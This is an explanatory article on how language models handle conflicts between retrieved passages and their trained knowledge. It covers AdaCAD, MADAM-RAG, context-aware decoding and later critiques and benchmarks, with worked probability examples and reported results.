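# AdaCAD and MADAM-RAG: Elias Stengel-Eskin's work on conflicts between what language models read and what they know

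## When a document contradicts what the model has learned

AdaCAD and MADAM-RAG are methods for handling disagreement between the sources a language model draws on. AdaCAD adjusts how strongly a model follows a text supplied with the question. MADAM-RAG has several copies of a model debate documents that contradict one another. Han Wang, Archiki Prasad, Elias Stengel-Eskin and Mohit Bansal developed both at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, AdaCAD in 2024 and MADAM-RAG in 2025.

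A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes the next-token distribution, which gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A rule then picks a token from this distribution, and the simplest rule, greedy decoding, always picks the most probable one. The model adds the chosen token to the text and computes a new distribution for the next step.

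Training shapes these probabilities and gives the model facts that it can later state without a document. Researchers call these facts parametric knowledge because the model stores them in its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. The text that a user or program supplies with the question also shapes the probabilities, and the facts stated there are called contextual knowledge, or simply the context. A disagreement between parametric and contextual knowledge is a knowledge conflict.

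*ADACAD* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) illustrates such a conflict with the number of times France has hosted the Summer Olympics. The example model's training data end in September 2022, when the count was two. The model is then given a document from July 2024 in which the count is three, but with greedy decoding it still answers two.

Suppose, for example, that without the document the model gives "two" a probability of 0.85 and "three" 0.05. With the document, "two" drops to 0.50 and "three" rises to 0.45. The document has changed the distribution a lot, but greedy decoding still produces "two" because it always picks the most probable token. AdaCAD uses the difference between the distributions with and without the document.

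Conflicts of this sort matter most in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Given a question, a RAG system searches the web or a collection of documents and puts the passages it finds in the model's context before the model answers. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) note in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, the paper that introduced MADAM-RAG, that ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI Overviews all include this kind of retrieval. Retrieval can supply newer or more obscure facts than the model retained from training, but it helps only if the passages are right and the model uses them.

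### Conflict with memory and conflict among documents

In the Olympics example, the context contradicts what the model has learned, but documents can also contradict each other. The main example in the MADAM-RAG paper is a question about the year Michael Jordan was born. One retrieved document gives 1963, the basketball player's birth year. Another gives 1956, which is correct for a professor of the same name, and a third gives 1998, which is false. A system that gives only one of these years will omit a correct answer, and a system that gives all three will include the false one. The paper covers conflicts caused by ambiguity, misinformation and noise.

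Comparing a model's output with and without the context reveals a conflict with the model's memory, but not which of several documents disagree with each other, or why. AdaCAD addresses conflict with memory, and MADAM-RAG addresses conflict among documents. The two kinds of conflict often occur together, since one of the conflicting documents may agree with what the model already learned.

### Either source can be the wrong one

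A model's parametric knowledge goes out of date. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) gives the example of Argentina's men's football team, who were world champions from 2022 until the 2026 final. A model trained between those dates learned that Argentina were the champions, which was true then but no longer is, so it should rely on an up-to-date document instead.

Parametric knowledge can also be wrong from the start. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT, without giving it any document, who produced the film *The Cardinal*. It named Martin Ransohoff and added a fluent paragraph about his career. The passage that contradicted this answer correctly named Otto Preminger. In another of their cases, the model correctly gave Paris as the capital of the Kingdom of France, but a fabricated passage put the capital in Néma and cited an official government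 website. The two cases look alike on the surface because each has an answer from memory, a different answer in the passage, and well-written support for both.

Errors of memory are also common. On PopQA, a set of questions about people, films and other entities, many of them obscure, GPT-4 answered 50.8% correctly without documents and 48.7% incorrectly. On StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require several steps of reasoning, it answered 77.3% correctly. A model that always follows the document, or always follows its memory, will therefore get many questions wrong. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge*, point out that most earlier studies covered only conflicts in which the model's memory was correct.

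### Making conflicts by swapping the answer

Researchers studying these situations need thousands of passages that contradict a model, and they usually manufacture them. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021), Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues introduced an automated procedure that is still widely used. It starts with a question, its answer and a passage containing the answer. Software checks that the answer is a person, date, number, organisation or place. It then picks a substitute, typically another answer of the same type from the same dataset, and replaces every occurrence of the original in the passage. In their example, the question is whom the United States fought in the First World War. The original passage records a declaration of war on Germany in April 1917, and the altered passage replaces Germany with Taiwan.

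The AdaCAD experiments use NQ-SWAP, a dataset of about 4,000 such items. In one, the question is how many episodes are in season 4 of the television drama *Chicago Fire*. The correct answer is 23, but the altered passage gives 10.

In such tests, the substitute becomes the official answer, so "10" is marked correct and "23" is marked wrong. High accuracy on NQ-SWAP therefore means that a model reproduces what is in the passage, not that it gives true answers, and on these items the two usually conflict. Llama 3 70B, one of the models in the AdaCAD experiments, answers the *Chicago Fire* question from memory with 22 when it sees no passage. Both 22 and the altered passage's 10 are false, but the model is marked correct if it switches from 22 to 10.

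There is a reasonable case for scoring this way. Longpre and colleagues wanted models that could keep up with a changing world, and a swapped answer stands in for a fact that changed after training. The AdaCAD prompt also includes an instruction to answer using only the references provided, so the passage's answer is the one requested. But a swapped passage can also stand in for a false document, in which case repeating its answer is a failure. In one experiment, Longpre and colleagues inserted substitutes of the wrong type, such as an organisation where the passage should have a date. When a word or name replaced a number or date, the model kept the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions resembling its training data. They remarked that models that behave this way might inadvertently have some protection against planted falsehoods, at least obvious ones.

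Swapped passages are also somewhat unnatural. Human graders judged 84% of the same-type substitutions fluent, compared with 98% of the original passages. A substitute of the same type can still make no sense. In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022) cite a question about which team the Lions played on Thanksgiving, for which the procedure supplied the answer "Heartbreak Hotel".

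### From ignoring the passage to following it

The first results suggested that models paid too little attention to the context. Longpre and colleagues trained versions of T5, a text-generating model from Google, to answer questions from a passage, and tested them only on questions they had answered correctly before the swap. They measured reliance on memory with a memorization ratio:

memorization ratio = original answers / (original answers + substitute answers)

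The ratio excludes the many answers that matched neither the original nor the substitute. Models trained on Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries, rarely gave the substitute more than half the time. In up to 20% of cases they reverted to the original answer, which no longer appeared in the passage. Models trained on questions about news articles did so in up to 75% of cases. Larger models did worse, with the ratio on familiar questions rising from under 15% at 60 million parameters to 50% or more at 11 billion.

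When the researchers added swapped passages to the training data, the ratio on the training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. Accuracy on unaltered news questions, which the model had not trained on, rose from 21.4% to 25.8%.

Xie and colleagues suspected that models resisted the swapped answers partly because the swap left the text incoherent. If "London" replaces "Washington D.C." in a sentence about the capital of the United States, the sentence still mentions the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT went on answering Washington D.C. They therefore had ChatGPT write whole passages from scratch in support of the contradicting answer. A separate model checked that each passage supported that answer, and they discarded questions on which the tested model changed its answer even when shown its own supporting text. The resistance mostly disappeared when the passages were coherent. When GPT-4 was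 shown two contradicting passages and none supporting its own answer, it kept that answer on PopQA only 8.9% of the time.

GPT-4 behaved differently when the evidence was mixed. It kept its original answer 50.3% of the time when one passage supported that answer and two contradicted it, and 75.4% of the time when there were two on each side. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias. The order of the passages also mattered, for some models a great deal. Google's PaLM 2 kept its own answer in 38.6% of cases when the supporting passage came first and in 72.2% when the contradicting one did. So when documents conflict, a model's answer seldom depends only on what they say. What the model has already learned and the order of the documents can also affect it.

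These results come from models from 2021 and 2023. Tests from 2026 find that leading models readily follow a single contradicting text, even a simple one. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, placed one false sentence before each of 450 PopQA questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models first committed to their own answers, the rates dropped to 85.1% and 84.0%. Instructions had a larger effect. When told to use their own knowledge, the five models in the study followed the false sentence in between 6% and 71% of cases, depending on the model. The near-total tendency to follow the context therefore depends partly on how the task is set up. *Memory vs. Context?* finds that post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant, also shifts the balance between context and learned knowledge,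 but in different directions in different model families.

Luo, Rath and colleagues reported a stricter test in *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (November 2026). They kept only questions that all five of their models, among them GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, answered correctly at least 80% of the time without help. They then supplied an encyclopedia-style article arguing for a plausible wrong answer. On these questions, most responses across the five models adopted the article's answer, although GPT-5.4 and Claude kept their own more often than the rest. Across these questions and two older sets of conflict questions, only about a third of responses mentioned any dispute. In a second experiment, with realistic writing tasks, the share of responses that flagged the false claim fell from nearly all to roughly a quarter as the claim became more plausible, and therefore harder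 for a reader to catch.

Wang and colleagues begin the AdaCAD paper with the older complaint that models overlook the context. That complaint fairly described much of the evidence available in 2024, particularly from swapped passages. For the leading models of late 2026, accepting a false document is at least as pressing a problem.

### Stengel-Eskin and his part in the work

Elias Stengel-Eskin studied cognitive science at McGill University and received a PhD in computer science from Johns Hopkins University in 2023, advised by Benjamin Van Durme. According to his CV, he was a postdoctoral researcher in Mohit Bansal's group at UNC from August 2023 to August 2025, when he became an assistant professor at the University of Texas at Austin. Both papers date from his time at UNC.

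Stengel-Eskin is the third of four authors on both AdaCAD and MADAM-RAG. The first author is Han Wang, a PhD student at UNC whom he lists among the students he has mentored. Stengel-Eskin's homepage announced AdaCAD in September 2024 as work "led by Han Wang", and the conference-video site Underline lists the AdaCAD presentation under Wang's name. The homepage only briefly announces the two papers, so their arguments are best read as the joint position of all four authors.

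Stengel-Eskin writes on his homepage that developing safe and robust agents means handling "uncertainty, ambiguity, and underspecification". He expects ambiguity and underspecification to matter more as the tasks given to AI systems grow. He has worked on these subjects since his doctorate, often from a linguistic perspective, for instance by studying questions that can be read in more than one way.

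Of Stengel-Eskin's own papers, *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) comes closest to knowledge conflict. Its method, persuasion-balanced training, has two models argue over trivia questions and scores each turn by how many correct answers it contains or leads to. It then trains a model on equal numbers of examples where it is right to keep an answer and where it is right to change one. This cut the rate at which Llama 3.1 70B adopted misinformation from 60.8% to 22.7%. Training on resistance alone cut it further, to 15.1%, but the model then rejected good corrections along with bad ones.

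## AdaCAD: following the context more closely as disagreement grows

AdaCAD builds on an earlier method, context-aware decoding (CAD). Neither method retrains the model, and both change only the step that picks a token from the next-token distribution. They run the model twice for every token, once with the passage and once without it. Both runs include the question and the answer written so far. The run without the passage shows what the model would write from parametric knowledge, and comparing the two distributions shows what the passage has changed.

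### CAD and its fixed weight

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, gave each possible next token y the following score:

score(y) = p(y | context) × [p(y | context) / p(y | no context)]^α

Dividing each score by the sum of all the scores turns them back into probabilities. The ratio in brackets is above 1 for tokens the passage made more probable and below 1 for tokens it made less probable. The exponent α sets how much the ratio counts. At α = 0 the ratio has no effect, and the model answers as it normally would with the passage in its context. At α = 1, if the passage tripled a token's probability, the rule triples it again. In terms of logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities, the rule is a subtraction: (1 + α) × the logit with context, minus α × the logit without it.

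Shi and colleagues set α to 0.5 for summaries and to 1 for knowledge conflicts, where they found that a stronger push away from memory worked better. On NQ-SWAP, the questions with swapped answers, CAD raised the accuracy of LLaMA 30B from 9.6% to 37.7%. MemoTrap's instructions go against a familiar phrase, for example by asking the model to complete "Better late than" so that the quote ends in "early". LLaMA 30B got 25.8% of these right with ordinary decoding and 50.6% with CAD.

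The gains were much smaller for FLAN-T5 11B, a model further trained to follow instructions. Its NQ-SWAP accuracy rose from 73.0% to 77.1%, but its accuracy on the unaltered questions fell from 85.5% to 82.5%. Shi and colleagues attributed the drop to FLAN-T5's earlier training on those questions.

CAD can do harm even when there is no conflict. If the passage leaves the distribution unchanged, every ratio is 1 and the weight has no effect. But real passages shift the probabilities at least a little, and a token that goes from very improbable to slightly less improbable can have a large ratio. Zhao, Monti and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models through Contrastive Decoding*, tested CAD at α = 0.5 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, using the dataset's own supporting passages. Llama 2 70B answered 76.07% correctly with ordinary decoding and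 31.36% with CAD.

### A weight that depends on the disagreement

Wang and colleagues kept CAD's formula but replaced the fixed α with a new value at each token, the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between the two distributions. Let P be the distribution without the passage and Q the distribution with it. The calculation averages them into a third distribution, M, measures how far P and Q each lie from M, and takes the mean of the two results:

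M = ½ (P + Q)

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

KL(P, M) = the sum over all tokens y of P(y) × log₂ [P(y) / M(y)]

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Unlike KL, JSD is the same whichever distribution comes first. With base-2 logarithms, it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no possible tokens, so AdaCAD never shifts the output further towards the passage than CAD does at α = 1.

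Two invented cases show how this works. In the first, the passage conflicts with the model's memory. The question is again how many times France has hosted the Summer Olympics, and the table groups together all tokens other than "two" and "three".

| Token | Without passage | With passage (greedy) | AdaCAD (α ≈ 0.17) | CAD (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "two" | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| "three" | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
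| other | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The JSD is about 0.173. The passage made "three" 8.4 times as probable. Raising 8.4 to the power of 0.173 gives about 1.45, so the score for "three" is 0.42 × 1.45, or about 0.61. The score for "two" falls from 0.48 to about 0.43. Dividing each score by the sum of all the scores, about 1.15, gives the probabilities in the table. Greedy decoding answers "two", while AdaCAD and CAD answer "three".

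In the second invented case, the passage and the model's memory agree on "two". The passage also makes an irrelevant token somewhat more likely, perhaps the first part of a name it mentions.

| Token | Without passage | With passage (greedy) | AdaCAD (α ≈ 0.04) | CAD (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "two" | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.32 |
| "three" | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| irrelevant | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.65 |

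The passage makes the irrelevant token 12 times as probable, though still improbable, and CAD multiplies that probability by 12 again. The JSD is only about 0.04, so AdaCAD multiplies the token's probability by about 1.1 and still answers "two".

Any fixed weight α between about 0.05 and 0.72 would also have worked here, giving "three" in the first case and "two" in the second. An adaptive weight helps only if real questions vary more than these two, or if nobody knows a good fixed value in advance.

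### Long outputs and access to probabilities

Wang and colleagues found that the JSD tends to be low over the first few tokens of summaries and other long outputs, possibly because models open with generic phrases whether or not they have seen the document. For these outputs, they therefore set α to the JSD or 0.3, whichever is larger. They chose 0.3 to match the highest JSD values they had seen on questions without a conflict. Khandelwal, Gupta and Agrawal (2025), who propose a successor to AdaCAD in *CoCoA*, object that this minimum is one more setting to choose in a method meant to avoid such settings.

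AdaCAD runs the model twice for each token, which roughly doubles the computation. It also needs the model's probabilities over its whole vocabulary, which companies that sell access to their models often do not provide. Wang and colleagues name GPT-4 as an example. Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, could not run methods of this kind on the newer GPT-5-mini or GPT-5.2 for the same reason.

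### Results on questions

Wang and colleagues, who published the paper at the NAACL conference in April 2025, tested four base models, meaning models without the further training that makes an assistant. The models were Llama 2 13B, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and Mistral 7B, all from 2023 and 2024. The researchers used six question-answering datasets: Natural Questions, NQ-SWAP, TriviaQA, PopQA, HotpotQA (whose questions require facts from several passages) and TabMWP (school mathematics problems about tables). The supplied text always supported the expected answer. For PopQA, for instance, they kept only questions for which their search had found a passage containing the answer. Models therefore scored well by following the passage, and the experiments don't show what happens when a passage misleads.

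Besides greedy decoding and CAD, the comparison included two methods that also adjust to each token. Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2024) proposed COIECD in *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint*. It measures how surprising each token is, compares that with the model's uncertainty without the passage to classify the token as conflicting or non-conflicting, and applies a different rule to each group. ConfCD, from Zhao and colleagues, sets the weight according to how confident the model is with and without the passage. Its original form also contrasts the relevant passage with an irrelevant one.

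Averaged over models and datasets, AdaCAD's accuracy was 14.21 percentage points higher than CAD's, 5.86 higher than ConfCD's, 4.82 higher than COIECD's and 2.41 higher than greedy decoding's. Nearly all of the gain over greedy decoding came from NQ-SWAP, where it averaged about 13 points, compared with about 0.2 points on the other five datasets. AdaCAD did better than greedy decoding with all four models on Natural Questions and worse with all four on TriviaQA, by between 0.1 and 3.2 points.

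CAD had the opposite pattern. It did better than AdaCAD on NQ-SWAP with every model except Mistral 7B, usually by more than 11 points, but on the other five datasets it averaged 18.58 points below greedy decoding. With Llama 3 8B, its TriviaQA accuracy was 40.2%, against 85.7% for greedy decoding. One question it missed asks how many steps the CN Tower in Toronto has. The passage gives 1,776 steps to the main deck and 2,579 to the platform above, then describes some notable climbs. Greedy decoding produced 1,776, which was also the model's answer from memory. CAD produced a remark about two of the climbers, and AdaCAD produced the expected answer, 2,579.

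To separate the effect of conflict from other differences between datasets, Wang and colleagues built a set of questions without conflict. They had Llama 3 70B answer 500 questions from Natural Questions with no passage, then put each answer, right or wrong, into the matching passage. In the *Chicago Fire* example, the passage now gives 22 episodes, the same as the model's answer. They compared the results on this set with the results on swapped answers.

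| Llama 3 70B, accuracy (%) | Swapped answers | Model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 51.6 | 88.2 |
| CAD | 79.6 | 64.0 |
| COIECD | 50.8 | 83.6 |
| AdaCAD | 62.8 | 86.4 |

AdaCAD is a compromise between greedy decoding and CAD. On swapped answers, it gained 11.2 points over greedy decoding, compared with CAD's 28. On questions without a conflict, it lost only 1.8 points, compared with CAD's 24.2. On these figures, AdaCAD is the best of the three if between about 14% and 57% of questions involve a conflict. Greedy decoding is best below that range, and CAD above it.

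As intended, AdaCAD's weights were higher when the passage disagreed with the model. The highest α it reached while answering a question averaged 0.45 when the passage contained a swapped answer and 0.28 when the passage contained the model's own answer. Since 0.28 is well above zero even without a conflict, the JSD must also reflect other differences, such as how the answer is phrased. The 0.45 average is less than half of CAD's fixed weight, which helps explain why CAD does better when every question involves a conflict.

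Wang and colleagues also measured how much each method reorders the 20 most probable tokens, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when the order stays the same. CAD reordered the tokens about equally with conflict (0.56) and without it (0.57). AdaCAD reordered them less than CAD did in both cases, and less without conflict (0.94) than with it (0.86).

### A better fixed weight

CAD's α of 1 came from experiments on conflicts, so CAD was at a disadvantage on ordinary questions. Wang and colleagues therefore used Llama 3 8B and 500 training questions per dataset to choose a separate α for each of the five datasets other than NQ-SWAP. They chose 0.25 for three datasets and 0.50 for HotpotQA and TabMWP. With these values, CAD averaged 59.17%, still below AdaCAD's 62.57%.

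This supports the claim that varying the weight works better than fixing it at 0.25 or 0.50, but it does not show that these datasets need any adjustment, because greedy decoding (CAD with α = 0) averages 62.89% on the same five. AdaCAD's practical advantage over greedy decoding therefore depends on the data containing enough real conflicts. It is more practical than CAD because users don't have to know beforehand how many conflicts there will be.

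### Results on summaries

The paper also covers three summarization datasets, two of which consist of news articles. The third, TofuEval, contains interviews and council meetings, and each summary must focus on a given topic. About a quarter of the topics are marginal to the conversation. AlignScore automatically measures how well the source text supports a summary.

On marginal topics, Llama 3 70B scored 61.19 with greedy decoding, 73.58 with CAD and 75.79 with AdaCAD. One of these topics was "Fiscal Year 2016", from a Long Beach city council meeting that was mostly about air quality. The transcript contains little about that year beyond the name of a budget report. With greedy decoding, the model added details about the report that were not in the transcript, and with CAD it went on to invent a speech by the city manager. With AdaCAD, it summarized the topic in one sentence, writing that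 the council had received and filed the report.

The other three base models also gained 17 to 23 points over greedy decoding on marginal topics. But CAD scored about as well as AdaCAD with the two smaller Llama models, and nearly five points higher with Mistral 7B. Most of the improvement on these topics therefore seems to come from contrasting the two distributions, which both methods do, rather than from the changing weight. The changing weight made a clearer difference on CNN-DM, one of the news datasets, where AdaCAD scored two to four points above CAD with every base model.

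### Models trained to follow instructions

The gains on question answering are much smaller for models further trained to follow instructions, which are the models most people use. The table gives average accuracy over the same six datasets.

| Instruction-tuned model | Greedy (%) | CAD (%) | AdaCAD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 49.26 | 52.96 | 52.12 |
| Llama 3 8B | 57.37 | 55.61 | 57.41 |
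| Llama 3 70B | 57.77 | 57.97 | 58.77 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.32 | 58.35 | 59.32 |

With instruction-tuned models, AdaCAD's average gain over greedy decoding fell from 2.41 points to about 0.7. Llama 3 8B showed almost no gain, and Mistral 7B did a point better with greedy decoding. Llama 2 13B gained the most, 2.86 points. Llama 3 70B gained 1 point but was the only one of the four to improve on all six datasets. On NQ-SWAP, CAD did best with all four models, and AdaCAD with Mistral 7B scored slightly below greedy decoding. The benefit for summaries also shrank. On TofuEval's marginal topics, AdaCAD improved the instruction-tuned Llama 3 70B by 2.5 points, compared with 14.6 for the base version.

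A likely reason is that instruction-tuned models already follow the passage more closely. With greedy decoding, three of the four gave the passage's answer on NQ-SWAP more often than their base versions did, leaving less for a method like AdaCAD to correct. FLAN-T5's small gains from CAD in 2023 fit this explanation.

These results all come from old models. Wang and colleagues expected conflicts to become rarer as models stored more knowledge, but not to disappear, because the world keeps changing after training ends. Tao and Agrawal later ran AdaCAD on somewhat newer instruction-tuned models, as a baseline for their method, NWCAD. They had GPT-4o mini judge the answers, so correct answers counted even if they were worded differently. Over ten sets of questions, AdaCAD's average was within about 0.2 points of ordinary decoding for Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B, and about 2 points higher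 for Llama 3.1 70B.

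## Whether the size of a disagreement shows which source is right

The more a passage disagrees with the model's memory, the further AdaCAD pushes the answer towards the passage. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, object that a large disagreement is no reason to trust the passage, because the JSD can reveal a conflict but not which side is right. To choose between the two, a system also needs evidence about each source and an estimate of how often its documents are right.

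### The symmetry argument

The JSD stays the same when the two distributions are swapped, so it can't show which source is right. Suppose the correct answer to a question is "three". In one case, the model remembers "two" and the passage supports "three". In another, the model remembers "three" and the passage supports "two". If the second case swaps the distributions of the first, the JSD is the same in both, even though the passage is right in the first case and the model's memory is right in the second.

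| Which source is right | "two" / "three" without passage | "two" / "three" with passage | JSD | AdaCAD's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage | 0.90 / 0.05 | 0.05 / 0.90 | 0.67 | "three" (right) |
| Memory | 0.05 / 0.90 | 0.90 / 0.05 | 0.67 | "two" (wrong) |

AdaCAD applies the same weight in both cases and gives the passage's answer in both, so it is right once and wrong once.

Symmetry alone does not settle whether the size of a disagreement shows which source is right, because real conflicts need not come in matched pairs. If the model in the top row were less sure of its memory and gave "two" 0.40, "three" 0.30 and everything else 0.30, the JSD would drop to about 0.30. If models are right more often when they are confident, a high JSD would be a sign that memory is right.

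Pham and Tran therefore also assume in their proof that, among conflicts, the JSD is statistically independent of which source is right. Under this assumption, no rule that uses the JSD can beat the best rule that ignores it, which is to always follow the context, always follow memory, or always abstain. If the context is right in fewer than half of conflicts, and no more often than memory, then pushing the model further towards the context as the JSD grows can only lower the score. Testing whether the assumption holds for real models requires experiments.

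### Why the share of right contexts matters

Bayes' rule gives the odds that the context is right and the model wrong:

odds for the context = (share of conflicts where the context is right / share where the model is right) × (probability of the evidence if the context is right / probability of the evidence if the model is right)

If the JSD is the only evidence and the premise holds, the second ratio is 1, so only the first matters. The first ratio can't be determined from a single question because it depends on where the system is used. It might be high for a well-kept company handbook and much lower for the open web.

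Pham and Tran score a right answer as 1, a wrong answer as −1 and an abstention as 0, so a system should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. They call a rule fixed if it does not depend on the share of contexts that are right. Suppose two fixed rules are each tested on 100 questions. One follows the context and scores 80 when every context is right and −60 when every context is false. The other relies mainly on memory and scores 30 and 10 in the same two cases.

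| Share of right contexts | Follows the context | Relies mainly on memory |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | −25 | 15 |
| 50% | 10 | 20 |
| 90% | 66 | 28 |

Each score is a straight line in the share of right contexts, because a fixed rule treats a question the same way however common false contexts are. For the rule that follows the context, replacing ten false contexts with ten right ones always adds 14 points. The lines cross when about 58% of contexts are right. If the share were known, a system could use whichever rule scores better on that side of the crossing.

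No fixed rule can beat a system that knows the share and chooses the best rule for it, but the theorem does not show how much worse a fixed rule does. A rule that could identify false passages from their content would score well whether the share was high or low, so knowing the share would add little.

### The GRACE test

To measure the loss, Pham and Tran built GRACE, a benchmark that keeps the question the same and changes only the context, which consists of facts from Wikidata, a public database. The context includes the right fact, leaves it out, replaces it with a false one, or includes both. For the question of who wrote *The Double Helix*, the false fact names Vladimir Lenin as the author. The table gives scores for Llama 3.1 8B on 675 questions, calculated as the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

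| Context | Plain reader | CAD | AdaCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 55.7 | 60.3 | 66.8 |
| Answer missing | 31.7 | 35.6 | 37.3 |
| False | −19.1 | −45.5 | −61.5 |
| Right and false together | 41.8 | 14.7 | 17.3 |

The plain reader is the same model with ordinary decoding. AdaCAD scored highest of the existing methods tested when the context was correct, but among the lowest when it was false.

The model could answer 267 of the questions correctly without any context. When it was given a false context for these questions, AdaCAD answered wrongly 69.7% of the time, CAD 47.9% and the plain reader 19.9%. All three gave the right answer only 11% to 13% of the time, so AdaCAD's extra wrong answers mostly replaced refusals to answer rather than right answers.

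Pham and Tran blame the push towards the context, but the prompts also differed. The plain reader's prompt said that neither source was automatically authoritative and that the model should reply "INSUFFICIENT" if neither supported an answer. AdaCAD ran with its own question-answering prompts, so part of the 50-point gap may come from the wording. CAD used the same prompts as AdaCAD but pushes harder towards the context, because its weight is always 1, while AdaCAD's cannot exceed 0.693 (the official code computes the JSD with natural logarithms). Yet CAD gave fewer wrong answers, so a stronger push does not always do more harm.

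### Whether the test matches the premise

GRACE can also show whether AdaCAD's weight depends on which source is right. When the context was false, the weight at the first token of the answer averaged 0.375 if the model knew the answer and 0.367 if it did not, a difference well within the margin of error. With a newer model, Qwen3.5-35B, the JSD was 0.169 in both cases.

Testing the premise requires comparing the weight when only the context is right with the weight when only the model is right. The 0.375 comes from cases where only the model was right, but the 0.367 comes from cases where both were wrong. The paper's appendix on the divergence repeats the check with other tokens and more questions, but always under false contexts, so it also lacks cases where only the context is right.

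The missing figure could change the conclusion in either direction. If it were well above 0.375, a large JSD would suggest that the context is right, as AdaCAD assumes. If it were well below, a large JSD would suggest that the model's memory is right, and AdaCAD would be adjusting most towards the context in the cases where it should not. Overall, the weight was slightly lower under right contexts (0.284, against 0.335 under false ones), but that average includes questions on which the model and the context agreed.

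The contexts are also unusual because they are database facts rather than prose, and in 101 of the 675 false ones the false answer is George Washington. But the same pattern of scores appeared on ClashEval, a set of questions with prose documents, most of which contain an altered fact. AdaCAD scored 78.9 on the unaltered documents and −67.0 on the altered ones, compared with 75.3 and −55.0 for the plain reader.

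Pham and Tran also propose a rival system, which they developed on GRACE questions. The model first writes short notes from its own knowledge in six separate runs, and a small network estimates how likely each note is to be true. The model then writes out what the context supports and what its own knowledge supports. A classifier chooses an answer or abstains, using the operator's figure for how often contexts are right. With that figure set to the true 25%, the system scored 35.0 over all four kinds of context, compared with 27.5 for the plain reader and 15.0 for AdaCAD.

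The system doesn't help where the model lacks the knowledge. On questions about housing law, Qwen3.5-35B's own answers were wrong 60% of the time, and the system scored 2.0 while the plain reader scored 11.4. Consistent answers can also be wrong. In one case, all six runs named John Maynard Smith as Richard Dawkins's doctoral adviser, but his adviser was Niko Tinbergen. Operators must also estimate the share of right contexts themselves, since the paper leaves a method for this to future work.

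### When following the context is the task

AdaCAD's defenders can reply that it is meant only to produce answers that follow the context, in line with the prompt's instructions, not to decide what is true. This suits cases where someone has already vetted the documents, such as an assistant that answers from a company's current policies.

The GRACE results support this reply. On GRACE's scores, AdaCAD overtakes the plain reader once about 79% of contexts are right, and on ClashEval the figure is about 77%. With Llama 3.1 8B, AdaCAD was the best of the existing methods when 99% of contexts were right. Pham and Tran advise against using their system where the context is curated and trusted. With Qwen3.5-35B, their system fell 16 points behind the plain reader on right contexts for questions about organisations, such as who owns or runs a company, partly because the model's memory was out of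 date.

AdaCAD thus takes the reliability of the documents for granted, and somebody else has to make sure that they deserve to win.

### What CoCoA and NWCAD change

In CoCoA, Khandelwal and colleagues replace the JSD with three signals: the Rényi divergence, which is another measure of disagreement; how much more certain the model becomes when it reads the passage; and how far the most likely token then leads the second most likely. The Rényi divergence generally changes when the two distributions are swapped, but at the order they chose, 0.5, it is as symmetric as the JSD. The other two signals treat the sources differently, but they measure how confident the passage makes the model, and a clearly written false passage can make it very confident.

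On the six question sets from the AdaCAD experiments, CoCoA's average accuracy was 4.7 to 9.2 points above AdaCAD's, depending on the model. With Llama 3 70B, CoCoA gave the passage's swapped answer 80.8% of the time, versus 62.8% for AdaCAD, and did about as well as AdaCAD when there was no conflict. Here too, the passage's answer counted as correct even when it was false.

CoCoA's published formula does not readily explain the gains. It blends the distributions with and without the passage, so if both rank the remembered answer above the passage's answer, the blend does too. Tao and Agrawal instead describe CoCoA as pushing beyond the with-passage distribution, as CAD does. In their tests on three newer instruction-tuned models, judged by GPT-4o mini, CoCoA averaged 3 to 12 points below AdaCAD.

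Their own method, NWCAD, first decides whether to use the context at all. At each token it follows these steps:

1. If the JSD is at most 0.3 and the model is confident without the context, NWCAD ignores the context.
2. Otherwise, if the model has a clear enough favourite with the context, NWCAD uses ordinary decoding with the context.
3. If neither applies, it falls back on a method such as CoCoA, which happens for only 1% to 2% of tokens.

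NWCAD protects correct answers from passages that add little. Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered from memory that the United States normalised relations with China on 1 January 1979. When the model was given a passage that mentioned a 1978 announcement, AdaCAD changed the answer to 1978, but NWCAD kept the 1979 date.

When answers had to match the expected wording, NWCAD beat AdaCAD in 27 of 30 comparisons across three models and ten sets of questions. Its average lead was 2 to 7 points, but only 1 to 2 points when GPT-4o mini judged the answers. The results on misleading passages are less stable. With Llama 3.1 8B, NWCAD scored 66.0% and AdaCAD 31.4% by exact wording, but 52.2% and 48.5% when GPT-4o mini judged the answers. In a smaller test of 100 questions with misleading passages, NWCAD scored 31%, against 29% for ordinary decoding with the context.

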